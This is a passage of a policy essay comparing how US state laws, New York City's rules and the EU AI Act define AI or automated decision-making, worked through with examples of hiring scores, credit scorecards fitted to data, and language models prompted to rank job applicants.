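California's privacy rules use the same term, ADMT, and their requirements for it also start on 1 January 2027. But *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes the two states' thresholds as "vastly different". In California, technology is ADMT only if a business uses it to "replace or substantially replace" human decision-making. CCIA (2026), a technology trade group, cited this wording when it asked Colorado to raise its "significantly lower threshold".

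Under California's rules, a business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses a technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, review it with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. An earlier draft would also have covered technology whose output was a key factor in a human decision, but the state's privacy agency dropped this in 2025.

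These requirements resemble Colorado's Standard 2, but software with a qualified reviewer falls outside California's definition. In Colorado it is still ADMT, and the review is evidence that the software had little influence.

California's privacy rules also apply only to businesses that the state's privacy law covers, which are broadly for-profit companies above certain size thresholds. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) notes that Colorado's act applies to several kinds of data that California's ADMT rules exempt, and expects it to shape AI policy more widely for that reason.

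A second set of California rules has a much lower threshold. Since October 2025, the state's Civil Rights Council has regulated "automated-decision systems" in employment, which include any computational process that makes a decision about an employment benefit or facilitates a human decision about one. Such a system may use AI, algorithms, statistics or other data processing techniques. The table shows how the rules would probably treat four uses of the same hiring score.

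| What the employer does | Colorado | California privacy rules | California employment rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everyone below 60 automatically | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Has a recruiter approve the top name and read nothing else | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Has a qualified recruiter give the score 49% and an interview 51% | Probably covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Has a qualified recruiter review everything and give the score slight weight | Probably not covered | Not covered | Covered |

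The employment rules can define the technology broadly because they add few duties. They mainly confirm that the state's existing ban on employment discrimination applies when an employer uses such a system, and they require employers to keep the relevant records for four years. Being covered therefore adds little burden for an employer that does not discriminate. California's privacy rules give people the right to be notified, to get information and, in some cases, to opt out, so businesses had more reason to contest that definition.

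### The case against using "AI" as the trigger

Schuett argues that laws should name whatever creates the risk, such as reinforcement learning, facial recognition or the ability to move objects in the physical world, instead of relying on the term "artificial intelligence". In Schuett's view, a legal definition should be neither over-inclusive nor under-inclusive, and it should be precise, easy to understand, practical to apply and able to survive technical change. Schuett argues that existing definitions of AI fail the most important of these requirements.

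Colorado's act does something similar by naming a use, decisions about people. But Schuett's argument is compatible with technical definitions. If a danger comes from one training method, a law that names that method may be better than one about decisions.

Another argument for dropping AI from the definition is that a fixed formula can harm people even if none of it was learned from data. The usual example is Arkansas, where in 2016 the Department of Human Services replaced nurses' judgement with an algorithm for deciding how many hours of home care disabled people on a Medicaid programme would get. Colin Lecher reported in *The Verge* in 2018 that the algorithm used about 60 facts from an assessment to place each person in a category with a set number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32. A lawsuit later revealed that the software had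 handled cerebral palsy incorrectly. A state judge blocked the system because the department had not given the public proper notice of the change.

The Arkansas case is strong evidence that a fixed formula can do serious harm, but weaker evidence that a test based on learning would have missed it. The formula didn't learn in use, and the cerebral palsy error was a mistake in implementing it. However, the formula's categories came from a system called Resource Utilization Groups, which researchers had developed partly by statistical analysis of how much staff time different patients needed. A lawyer could therefore argue that the formula was learned during what the European Commission calls the building phase. Under a definition based on decisions, nobody would have to research the origin of the categories before helping Dobbs.

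Colorado's definition of ADMT would easily cover such a formula, and the law's list of consequential decisions includes health care and public benefits. But its duties apply to a "person doing business in Colorado", and it's unclear whether that includes a state agency. California's privacy rules cover businesses and not government departments. The best-known example used to argue for regulating decisions instead of AI could therefore fall outside both laws, because a state agency made the decision.

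### What the broader definition costs

The main objection to decision-based definitions is that they cover ordinary software, such as the $75,000 income check. Colorado deals with this by listing exceptions, and the list shows how hard it is to write a definition without referring to technology. Colorado's basic definition does not depend on machine learning, but the legislature needed the term to specify which spreadsheets are exempt.

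The other objection is that the dispute only moves from how somebody built the system to how much it influenced the decision, which can be harder to prove. An investigator can check the history of a model's weights if the vendor kept records, and that history is the same for every applicant, whereas a recruiter's reasons vary by applicant. Notes that an employer writes to rebut a presumption will also tend to favour the employer. The same software could be covered for one hire and not for the next.

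The old approach has these problems too. Employers in New York City have to establish both how much a score counted and where its weights came from, while a Colorado employer mostly needs evidence about its own staff. Rejected applicants also want to know whether anybody read their application, and the dispute in Colorado is closer to that question.

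## A credit scorecard whose points were fitted to data

A clerk could use a credit scorecard by hand, adding up a loan applicant's points for income, past late payments and so on. But in a typical modern card, a computer calculated the points from the records of past borrowers, so the card contains learned weights even though it looks like a list of written rules.

The origin of the points matters most in the EU, where credit scoring is on the AI Act's high-risk list. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give the example of a system that turns someone's payment behaviour and income into a number to support a mortgage decision, which is a fair description of a scorecard. But the general part of the draft, the Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), confirms that the high-risk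 duties do not apply if a bank's scorecard is not AI.

Those duties are about a year away. IT Finanzmagazin's *Für den Bias-Test im Kreditscoring bleibt nur ein Jahr* (2026) reports that Isaca, an association of IT auditors, is already urging lenders to test their scoring for bias because retraining a model takes months.

### How repayment records become points

*When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, a June 2026 study from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, describes two credit scorecards that predict whether a borrower will fall at least 90 days behind on a payment. The researchers built the scorecards from 70% of the records in a public data set of 150,000 borrowers and tested them on the other 30%. They removed age and number of dependants from the data by hand, for ethical reasons.

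Building a card starts with "binning", which means dividing each input into ranges. Each range then gets a number called its weight of evidence (WoE):

WoE = ln(share of all good borrowers in the range / share of all defaulters in the range)

For example, one trial range contained everyone with a monthly income of at least 9,900. It held 13.7% of the good borrowers but 8.7% of the defaulters, so its WoE is ln(13.7 / 8.7), or about 0.45. A positive WoE means that good borrowers are over-represented in that range.

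Logistic regression then combines the inputs:

ln(odds of repaying) = b + w₁ × WoE₁ + w₂ × WoE₂ + …

The odds are the chance of repaying divided by the chance of defaulting, so a borrower with a 95% chance of repaying has odds of 19. A computer sets b and the weights by reducing an error measure, much as it did for the hiring model.

The last step turns these quantities into whole points. The researchers decided that 20 extra points should double the odds. Doubling the odds adds ln 2 to their logarithm, so one unit on the logarithmic scale is worth 20 / ln 2, or about 28.9 points:

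points = 28.9 × w × WoE

Both cards give 8 points to a borrower with no payments 30 to 59 days late in the past two years. The WoE for that row is 0.532, and 28.9 × 0.532 is 15.4, so w must be about 8/15.4, or 0.52. The weight is well below 1 because other inputs, such as longer delays, carry some of the same information. A borrower with two or more of these late payments gets −29 points on one of the cards. This is 37 points fewer, which divides the estimated odds of repaying by about 3.6 (2 to the power of 37/20).

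The printed table shows only the 8 and the −29. Nobody could tell from those numbers alone that a person chose the scale and a computer fitted the weight to data.

### Two cards with nearly the same results

The two cards differ in who chose the ranges and the inputs.

| | Automatic card | Manual card |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges for each input | Chosen by a decision-tree program | Chosen by people |
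| Inputs | Six, chosen by a program | Six, chosen by people |
| Weights | Logistic regression | Logistic regression |
| AUROC | 0.8517 | 0.8502 |
| Average precision | 0.3737 | 0.3602 |

For the automatic card, the decision tree kept splitting an input at the point that best separated defaulters from other borrowers. The researchers required each range to contain at least 5% of the borrowers and the risk to rise or fall steadily from one range to the next. Another program then added inputs one at a time, always taking the one that most improved average precision, and stopped when the gain fell below 0.002.

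For the manual card, people studied tables of default rates and adjusted the ranges themselves. They dropped any input whose pattern they could not explain intuitively or that did too little to separate good borrowers from defaulters.

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen good borrower gets a better score than a randomly chosen defaulter, so both cards rank about 85% of such pairs correctly. Average precision measures how well a card concentrates defaulters among the people it rates as riskiest. Random ranking would score about 0.07, because about 7% of the borrowers defaulted. The automatic card scores slightly higher on both measures.

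The automatic and manual cards share five of their six inputs. The sixth is the ratio of debt payments and living costs to income on the automatic card, and the number of property loans on the manual card. With the researchers' starting value of 600, a borrower with a monthly income of 6,000, no late payments, one property loan, a debt ratio of 0.3 and card balances at 8% of their limits scores 644 points on the automatic card and 646 on the manual card.

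### Five levels of inference

The researchers use the cards to illustrate a scale for how far data shaped a system.

| Level | What the data determine | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because people fixed the whole calculation | Hand-written rules |
| 1 | The numbers in a formula whose form people chose | Linear or logistic regression |
| 2 | Which of several predefined options to use | Automatic selection of inputs |
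| 3a | The structure of the model, in a form people can read | Decision trees |
| 3b | The structure, with no readable set of rules | Scoring a case by its most similar past cases |
| 4 | Also the features that the model works with | Large language models |

The personnel manager's program is at level 0, and the hiring model fitted to the records of Ana, Ben and Cal is at level 1. A system with several components has the same level as its highest-level component. The decision tree therefore puts the automatic card at level 3a, and the manual card stays at level 1.

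The researchers are confident that level 0 is outside the EU definition and that levels 3 and 4 are inside it, and they leave levels 1 and 2 open. Level 1 may fall outside if the European Commission's paragraph on optimisation excludes regression, but one could also argue that fitting the weights already derives a model from data. The scale covers only systems that learn, so a low level doesn't always put a system outside the Act. For example, the medical expert systems that the Commission treats as AI would sit at level 0.

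The researchers rate the manual card level 0 because people made the decisions, but this also gives those people slightly too much credit. They tried out ranges to maximise a statistic that measures how well the ranges separate good borrowers from defaulters, which is much the same search that the tree carried out, only slower. Data shaped the ranges of both cards. The difference is whether a person or a program did the searching, and it is not obvious why that should matter to a borrower.

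### The cards under each definition

A third card helps to separate the definitions. Suppose a credit committee made up all its points from experience, without fitting anything to data.

| Definition | Automatic card | Manual card | Committee's card |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's wording | Met | Met on the broader reading | Not met |
| OECD-style wording | Met | Probably met | Disputed |
| EU AI Act | Almost certainly met | Disputed | Probably not met |
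| Colorado's act | Met if used to help decide on a loan | Same | Same |

New York City's law covers jobs, not loans, so only its wording matters here. A computer chose the automatic card's inputs and their relative importance to improve the card's predictions, so the card meets even the strict reading, which requires the computer to identify both. People chose the manual card's inputs, so it qualifies only if "at least in part" means that fitted weights are enough. That broader reading was the better one for the hiring model, and it is also the better one for credit.

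The manual card is the hard case in the EU. ICCL's argument for covering regressions used in decisions about people fits it well, because the card's output is the assessment of the borrower.

Colorado's definition covers all three cards, including the committee's, if the lender runs them on a computer. California's privacy rules do too, unless a qualified person reviews each application and makes the decision.

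### Judging the whole workflow

The study's main practical lesson is that regulators should look at everything that went into a system. An inspector who examined only the last step of the automatic card would find a logistic regression and put the card at level 1. The tree that set the ranges is not an AI system on its own either, because it produces no prediction or decision about anyone. The inspector would have to consider both steps together to see that much of the card's structure was derived from data.

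This is a sound rule, and the credit industry accepts a version of it. The German Banking Industry Committee's *Key Considerations for the Implementation of the AI Act* (2026), a position paper on behalf of about 2,500 banks and insurers, asks regulators to judge how a system works as a whole. It accepts that a regression can be part of an AI system if other methods materially influence the choice of inputs and fixed rules don't fully determine that influence. The automatic card arguably meets that description. A bank could reply that its decision tree follows fixed rules about where to split, but every other learning program follows fixed rules too.

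The researchers' other rule is harder to defend. Under it, the automatic card keeps its level if an expert merges two similar income ranges, because the tree's structure remains. But the researchers say that an expert who replaces the tree's ranges with new ones "destroys the capability to infer".

That overstates the effect under the researchers' own scale. If people replace only the income ranges, the card still uses the tree's ranges for the other inputs and stays at level 3a. If they replace all the ranges, the inputs are still the ones a program chose, which puts the card at level 2. If they also choose the inputs again themselves, a computer still sets the weights, so the card ends at level 1, where the researchers say the law is unclear.

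Banks might also try to evade the rule. The automatic card's lowest income range ends at 3,332.5. An analyst could change that to 3,300, adjust every other boundary in the same way, and record that a human had set them all. The researchers don't say how different the new ranges must be. In their experiment, doing the work by hand lowered average precision by only 0.0135, so a bank might accept a slightly worse card to avoid the high-risk duties.

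Real human review is still useful. Someone who has rebuilt every range can explain why each one is there, and may notice an input that doesn't belong. But the way to encourage such review is to require it, as the Act's high-risk rules on human oversight partly do, rather than exempt a scorecard from those rules once someone has edited it.

### What lenders and insurers want

In January 2024, before the Act was final, the *Joint Industry Statement on AI Definition* (2024), from the European Banking Federation (EBF) and other groups including credit bureaus, proposed covering simpler techniques such as regression only when developers combine them with machine learning. In *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU’s definition of AI system*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that a dispute between Commission departments over logistic regression had delayed the guidelines on the definition.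 Leaseurope, which represents leasing companies, says that it and other financial groups helped move the Commission towards a narrower interpretation.

The industry still seems worried, however. The German banks and insurers wrote in April 2026 that the EU's AI Office might be reconsidering its position. That month the EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA, asked for generalised linear models, which include linear and logistic regression, to stay outside the Act, according to MLex's *Insurers seek to exclude their risk-assessment models from EU’s AI Act* (2026). Insurers have used these models since the 1980s.

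Actuaries read the guidelines differently. AAE (2026), the European actuarial association, endorsed EIOPA's letter and said the guidelines already exclude these models from the definition. DAV (2026), its German counterpart, found that the guidelines leave considerable room for interpretation. DAV is right, and AAE's request to write the exclusion into the Act suggests that it also sees a risk that the models could be included.

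Some of the industry's arguments are weak, such as the Association of German Banks' claim to the Financial Stability Board (an international body of financial regulators) that a stand-alone logistic regression doesn't infer how to generate its output. That may be true of the finished scorecard, but the Commission looks mainly at how a system was built.

Lobbyists also repeat the argument that these models are not AI because they do not change after release. The Act's wording does not support this argument, which would exempt far more than regression. In *AI's impact on banking*, Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) describe workshops that European banking supervisors held with 13 banks using AI for credit scoring or fraud detection. The banks used decision trees and neural networks, but none let a model keep learning after deployment, so hardly any of their models would count as AI if fixed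 models were excluded. Singh and colleagues also noted that there was "no clarity yet" on whether logistic regression counts as AI under the Act.

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, has a better argument. Its *Opinion of the European Central Bank of 13 March 2026* (2026) asks legislators to exclude generalised linear models used for credit scoring from the high-risk category, on the grounds that people can fully explain these models through a small, stable set of numbers. A bank can tell a borrower that two late payments took 37 points off their score, which is a better explanation than most neural networks allow.

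This argument is about risk, so it doesn't depend on what "infers" means. AFME, the bank lobby group, cites the ECB to support its view that static regression is not AI at all, but a model can be AI without being high-risk. The ECB itself doesn't keep the questions of definition and risk separate, since it suggests that the Commission could also make the change in its guidelines on the definition of AI.

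Explainability would not distinguish the two Fraunhofer cards, because both are short tables that a borrower could read. The ECB's exclusion would not apply to regressions that form part of more complex AI systems. It is unclear whether a decision tree that ran once, during development, makes the automatic card such a system. The ECB may also have changed its position on trees. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the ECB's *Opinion of the European Central Bank of 29 December 2021* (2021) proposed exempting stand-alone decision trees under human supervision along with regression, but the 2026 opinion names only the linear models.

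A scorecard can be unfair even when everyone can see its points. If people in one district have lower incomes because of past discrimination, points for income will carry that disadvantage into lending. The ECB also objects that banks already face close supervision of these models. That is a reason to avoid making banks do the same work twice, and the Act already partly avoids this. The ECB acknowledges in its opinion that a bank can satisfy some of the Act's provisions by complying with similar financial rules.

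### The American insurance surveys

US insurance regulators faced the same problem when they asked insurers how much AI they use. *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Health Insurance Survey Filing Guidance and Data Definitions* (2024), from the NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators, went to large health insurers in 16 states. It counts generalised linear models as machine learning. It also counts systems that choose which data to rely on from several alternatives, as the automatic card's selection program did.

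The same document then excludes static "scorecards" that map a consumer's characteristics to decisions, along with tables of points for risk classes. If an insurer fitted a logistic regression and printed the result as a table of points, its product could be on both the included and excluded lists. The insurer could resolve the conflict by reporting the regression and leaving out the table, but the table is the same regression, rescaled and rounded. Alternatively, the exclusion could cover only tables that people wrote from experience, but the document does not say this.

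The regulators were not consistent across types of insurance either. The NAIC's *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (2025) notes that the health survey, unlike the surveys of car and home insurers, deliberately included generalised linear models. A higher figure for AI use among health insurers could therefore reflect the wording of the question. The survey's definition affects little else, because it only determines what an insurer reports. In the EU, a similar choice could determine whether a lender has to meet the high-risk requirements.

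### Should the duties depend on a card's history?

How a card was made arguably matters. Lenders often start with hundreds of candidate inputs, according to the Fraunhofer researchers, and a program that searches them for accuracy may pick one that stands in for ethnicity without anyone considering it. People who build a card by hand have to look at every input they keep. An automatic search therefore needs a closer check, but a manual card still needs one, since people can choose bad inputs too.

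The history is also easier to establish for a bank than for an employer in New York City. The German banks say they document their models' assumptions, track versions and have independent reviewers. A supervisor can ask for those files. But a small lender that bought its scorecard from a vendor may have only the table of points.

A boundary of 3,332.5 in the table looks like a program's output, since a person would more likely choose a round number such as 3,000. But for late payments, which come in whole numbers, the tree's ranges are exactly the same as the ones people chose, and the points differ by at most one. A card that used only inputs like these could be identical whichever method produced it.

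Two borrowers could then lose their loans over the same 37 points, but only one might be entitled to an explanation. The AI Act's right to an explanation covers only high-risk AI systems, so the borrower with the automatic card would have that right, and the borrower with the manual card might not, unless another law gave it to both. A lender can defend the difference by pointing to its development files, but the difference would be hard to justify to the borrower who gets no explanation.

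## A language model prompted to rank job applicants

A borrower can read the table of points in a credit scorecard. A recruiter who asks a language model to score applicants may have no such table to show them, because no single stored weight in the model represents experience or education. Who decides how much each criterion counts depends on how the employer organises the work.

Suppose an employer wants to score an applicant called Dana on experience, skills and education. One option is a written formula. The model reads Dana's CV and gives 80 for experience, 60 for skills and 70 for education, and ordinary code weights the scores 40, 30 and 30 per cent:

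0.4 × 80 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.3 × 70 = 71

The employer can also state the same percentages in the prompt and have the model return one overall score. Or it can use an optimised prompt, which software rewrites repeatedly until the model's rankings match the records of past hires as closely as possible. None of these methods changes the model's stored weights.

| | Written formula | Stated weights | Optimised prompt |
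|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the criteria | The employer | The employer | The employer and the software |
| Who states their relative importance | The employer | The employer | The software |
| What judges the CV | The model | The model | The model |
| What combines the criteria | Ordinary code | The model | The model |

Weights stated in prompts are often vaguer than percentages. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) prompts a model to give "extra weight to identical core responsibilities", to weight recent experience more heavily, and then to produce a final score.

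Even with the written formula, the employer controls less of the ranking than the percentages suggest. Another applicant, Eli, gets 60, 80 and 80, for a total of 72, one point ahead of Dana. If the model had given Dana slightly more credit for her last job and scored her experience at 85, her total would have been 73 and she would have finished first. The employer decided how much experience counts against education, but the model determined how much a job title or a two-year gap counts towards the experience score.

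### Do models use the weights they are given?

Stating the weights in the prompt gives the same result as the formula only if the model applies them. If the model judges each criterion as before but behaves as if experience counted for 60% and the other two for 20% each, Dana gets 74 and Eli 68, which reverses their order. Nobody could tell from reading the prompt that this had happened.

A model's scores follow a fairly regular set of weights even when nobody gives it a formula. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash score 10,800 invented freelancer profiles against 16 project briefs on a ten-point scale. The profiles contained every combination of the attributes, so the researchers could measure the effect of each one separately. Too little experience lowered a freelancer's score by 2.25 points, having no track record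 on the platform lowered it by 1.2, and a poor skills match lowered it by 0.7. A weighted sum of the attributes explained 90% of the variation in the scores.

Those weights changed with the rest of the prompt. Skills, experience and reputation counted for more when the brief was for remote work. Skills and socio-demographic characteristics had more influence when the researchers asked for rankings instead of individual scores. The model also gave lower scores to freelancers who charged less than the client's budget, which few clients would tell it to do. The experiment tested only one model, using invented profiles, but the platform was using that model.

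In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four newer models on CVs for 14 jobs. They removed qualifications that the job description listed as required and measured how far the scores fell. In 39 of the 56 combinations of job and model, some required qualifications counted for more than others. When comparing two CVs, all four models picked the stronger one more often if it came second in the prompt, so a CV's position was an unintended input.

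The same experiments show that a score of 71 means little by itself. For each model, Roy and colleagues found the cut-off score that best matched the model's own recommendations to shortlist or reject. The cut-off was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 56 for Nemotron-3-Ultra, but 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. By those cut-offs, the first two models would shortlist Dana and the other two would reject her.

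Naming the criteria in the prompt gives the employer only limited control. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a review of research on language models as judges, reports that models frequently rely on their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 models choose the better of two answers to a question and also compare the answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity and correctness. Even when two models chose different winners, they agreed about the attributes in 85.9% of comparisons, leaving out two erratic models. Much of their disagreement was about how much each attribute mattered.

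The researchers then put the six most influential attributes into a prompt as a list of criteria, and concluded that such lists "do not provide direct control over attribute weights". One model chose more accurately with the list, but its apparent weights moved further from the target. The list didn't include percentages, so an employer might hope that adding them would work better.

The closest test of how models follow numbers in a prompt comes from medicine. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, told GPT-5 and two other models how severe each kind of diagnostic mistake was. If missing an illness is five times as bad as a false alarm, a doctor who has to choose should diagnose the illness whenever its probability is above one in six. The researchers could therefore use a model's diagnoses and the probabilities it reported to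 estimate the severity it was really assigning to each mistake. The models usually moved towards the severities in the prompt, but often stopped short or went too far. Some moved the wrong way, including GPT-5 in 12.5% of settings with a lot of reasoning and in 25% with very little.

None of these experiments gave a model weights of 40, 30 and 30 for three hiring criteria. Those percentages are a simpler instruction than the costs of medical errors, and newer models may follow them better. But together, the experiments make it hard for an employer to claim that the percentages in its prompt fully determine how the model ranks applicants.

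Asking the model for separate scores alongside the overall one does not solve the problem either. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, had older models rate chatbot answers on five criteria and give an overall verdict in the same response. On average, the ratings left about 55% of the variation in the verdicts unexplained. An employer that wants its weights of 40, 30 and 30 applied should have ordinary code calculate the overall score.

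The model's own explanation is also weak evidence. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between two options, each with four attributes, and name the attribute that mattered most. A regression fitted to a model's earlier choices predicted its new ones about 80% of the time, but the model named the regression's most influential attribute only 61% of the time. An auditor would learn more by changing one detail of a CV at a time and checking how the score changes, as Hoffmann and colleagues did.

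### When software or examples set the weights

A prompt optimiser automates the trial and error that people do by hand. It runs a prompt on cases with known answers and scores the results. A language model then reads the mistakes and suggests new wording, and the optimiser keeps the version that scores best. *GEPA* (2025) compared one such method with reinforcement learning that changes a model's weights, and found that rewriting the prompt can give better results. *AdaGEPA* (2026) adapts how the optimiser allocates its feedback.

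An optimiser can set the importance of inputs without changing a stored weight, as the records of Ana, Ben and Cal show. Their managers' ratings put Cal first, Ana second and Ben third. If the original prompt leads the model to rank people by years of experience, the order is Cal, Ben, Ana, with two of the three pairs in the right order. The optimiser tries adding "count the test score twice as much as experience". The model now ranks them Cal, Ana, Ben, which is right for all three pairs, so the optimiser keeps the sentence in the prompt.

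The prompt is the personnel manager's formula written in English. New York City's rule doesn't cover the formula if the manager devised it. But if software finds it by testing prompts against past ratings, a computer has identified the relative importance of the inputs to make a prediction more accurate, and the rule doesn't require that importance to be stored as a number. If the software also holds back some records for testing, it would have met the stricter wording of the city's earlier drafts.

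Many employers and vendors do this work by hand instead. *Building Interpretable Feature Representations for Resume-Vacancy Matching by Distilling Production LLM Signals* (Chekin, Malyugin and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial service in which a language model labelled how well CVs matched vacancies. The developers found that the model credited people with skills they had not used recently, so they split "skill match" into four labels. Over a three-week pilot, they rewrote prompts by hand in response to recruiters' corrections. They released a new version only if it fixed the error without making the results worse on 192 values that people had already checked.

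Much like the people who built the manual credit scorecard, these developers used data to guide their choices but made the changes themselves. If the rule depends on whether a person or a program did the searching, the prompts from the pilot count as found by a person and the optimiser's sentence as found by a program.

The same service has since moved to a system that is easier to classify. The language model now only labels training data, and a smaller model, trained on 168,772 labelled pairs of vacancies and CVs, handles recruiters' requests. A computer set the smaller model's weights to classify such pairs more accurately, so it matches New York City's wording much better than the general-purpose language model does.

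Instead of choosing 40, 30 and 30 for the written formula, an employer could fit the three percentages to its records of past hires. That would be ordinary regression with a language model supplying the inputs, and the rule would cover it on the same reading that covers the model fitted to Ana, Ben and Cal. Cao and colleagues did something similar with their 87 attributes. They left the language models unchanged and fitted only the weights that combined the models' judgements, and average agreement with the reference answers rose from 66.5% to 72.0%.

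In-context learning is harder to classify. A recruiter could paste the records of Ana, Ben and Cal into the prompt and ask the model to predict a rating for Dana. In laboratory experiments, small models of the same design were trained on many prompts of this kind. Given examples from a new linear formula, they can predict nearly as well as an ordinary regression, without any change to their stored weights. It is less clear what the examples contribute in a large language model. The model may use them to learn how experience and test scores relate to ratings, or mostly to learn what sort of answer to give, in which case its training still determines how much each input counts.

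If the model does pick up the relationship, a computer has identified the relative importance of the inputs, even though it uses the result once and discards it. Dherin and colleagues' proof that a prompt acts like a temporary change in weights gives this argument some support. But no software measured and reduced the error in the way the optimiser did. The recruiter presumably added the examples to improve the predictions, which might satisfy the definition's wording on accuracy if a person's purpose is enough. The stored weights matter either way, because the model's ability to use the examples came from training.

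### The narrow and broad readings in New York City

New York City's wording clearly fits the optimised prompt. With the written formula and the stated weights, no computer has adjusted anything for the employer, so any argument that the wording applies has to rest on the model's original training.

An employer's lawyer would start with the words "in order to improve the accuracy of the prediction or classification". The rule's own example of a prediction is a candidate's likelihood of success. The developer trained the language model to predict text and earn rewards, not to predict who would do well in this employer's sales team. The phrase "at least in part" doesn't defeat this argument, because it describes how much of the identifying a computer has to do, not the purpose. The lawyer would add that the employer itself wrote down the relative importance of the criteria.

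The employer's tool is arguably covered because the statute applies to any *tool* "derived from" the *techniques* that the rule defines. On this argument, training a language model is such a technique because it generates predictions of the next token, and a computer sets the weights to make those predictions more accurate. The hiring tool then derives from that technique, whatever the recruiter asks it to do. Reinforcement learning does not change this, because it adjusts weights that pre-training had already set.

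The lawyer's distinction between predicting text and predicting success is also less sharp than it sounds, because a language model produces "71" by predicting tokens. But a model can predict very accurately what number a recruiter would write after Dana's CV and still be wrong about how well she would do the job.

The broad reading is better, even though it makes the words about accuracy nearly redundant, since nearly all machine learning improves the accuracy of something. The narrow reading would let a vendor replace a purpose-built hiring model with a general chatbot and stop paying for audits, even though the chatbot might be harder to check. Exempting general-purpose models would also be odd, because the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection broadened the definition in 2023. The broad reading would still exclude hand-written programs.

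On the broad reading, the stated-weights version probably qualifies. The employer supplied the percentages, but the experiments suggest that the model's training also affects how much each criterion counts, and the phrase "at least in part" covers that partial influence.

The case with a written formula is less certain and may depend on what the model does with the CV. If it only finds "six years" and "master's degree" and enters them in a form, it is close to the transcription tools that the rule leaves out, and people have set the importance of each qualification. If it scores Dana's experience at 80 out of 100, it has already weighed the details of her career, and the formula only combines the results. The formula then resembles the manual controls on a fitted model, which don't remove the computer's part in setting the weights.

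Employers probably won't get quick guidance on any of this. In a review of the city's enforcement, Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that the department acknowledged its limited technical expertise. The department had arranged to get help from the city's technology office but did not consistently use that help when deciding whether tools met the definition.

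### The OECD, Utah and EU definitions

The purpose of the training no longer matters under an inference-based definition. All three versions of the hiring tool use a model that derived its method from data, so they "infer" even under the narrow view that excludes hand-written programs.

Older texts that list only "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" also cover this system, because Dana's score is a prediction or a recommendation. Their omission of "content" could matter if the recruiter used the same model to draft interview questions. The system also easily meets the older requirement of "human-defined objectives", because the recruiter's prompt contains the objective.

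Illinois applies its OECD-style definition to employment, and its ban covers AI that has a discriminatory effect, even an unintended one. Because the definition includes generative AI, the Washington Legal Foundation advises employers to look for AI features in broader software as well as in specialised hiring tools. Illinois also bars employers from using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. An employer could tell the model to ignore addresses, but models don't reliably follow instructions about how to weigh factors, so the employer should test whether changing the address changes the score.

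The model also meets Utah's requirements of training on data and non-scripted output. But Utah's law mostly requires telling people that they are dealing with generative AI. DLA Piper's *AI Laws of the World* (2026) says this duty applies to regulated professions in high-risk interactions and when consumers ask. Dana never talks to the model that scores her CV, so meeting the definition may have no consequences for the recruiter.

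The European Commission's guidelines remove most of the doubt about whether the tool meets the EU definition, because they count next-token training among the techniques that allow a system to infer. It doesn't matter that the developer trained the model to predict text and the recruiter wants to predict performance. The written formula doesn't take the tool outside the definition either, because the exclusion covers only rules that people "solely" defined.

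### Colorado's natural-language exclusion

Colorado's act covers all three versions if the score materially influences who gets the job. Its exclusion for natural-language tools should rarely help an employer that uses a chatbot to rank applicants. The exclusion applies to technology that communicates with consumers, and a tool that only the recruiter sees may not do that. The exclusion also doesn't cover a tool configured for a consequential decision, and a prompt that begins "rank these twenty applicants" is good evidence that someone configured the tool for one.

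The developer can't keep the exclusion just by having an acceptable use policy. But it would be harsh if the developer lost the exclusion for every other customer because one recruiter misused the model, so it makes more sense to apply the exclusion to each use separately.

The exclusion for clerical tools is more useful. The act covers a model that ranks CVs but not one that "solely" summarises them for a recruiter. But summarising a CV involves choosing what to include. If the model leaves out Dana's volunteer work and includes Eli's, it has affected how much that work counts without producing a score. An employer could use this exclusion to avoid most of the act while letting the model shape what recruiters know about each applicant.

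Connecticut's Senate Bill 5, which regulates hiring tools from October 2027, uses New York City's term "automated employment decision tool" but not its test of whether a computer set the weights. As the Washington Legal Foundation describes it, the definition covers technology that processes personal data and computes an output that is a substantial factor in an employment decision. It therefore makes no difference under this definition whether a person or an optimiser wrote the prompt. Connecticut employers must give applicants written notice about the tool but do not need a bias audit.

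### Why foundation-model laws do not cover the prompt

Some newer laws regulate the model itself. California's Senate Bill 53 defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The EU AI Act defines a "general-purpose AI model" as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The language model behind the recruiter's tool fits both definitions, but the laws then use the amount of training computation to determine which models or developers their duties cover.

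| Category | Main threshold |
|---|---|
| EU general-purpose model | More than 10²³ training operations, as a guide, for models that generate text, speech, images or video |
| EU general-purpose model with presumed systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ training operations |
| California frontier model | More than 10²⁶ training operations, including later fine-tuning |
| California large frontier developer | A frontier model and annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates |

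The 10²³ figure comes from the European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, and the other thresholds are in the laws themselves. According to DLA Piper, the main duties of large frontier developers in California are to publish transparency reports and a framework for managing catastrophic risk, secure unreleased model weights, and respond to critical safety incidents. An employer that only writes prompts has no model weights to secure and has not trained a frontier model, whatever its revenue.

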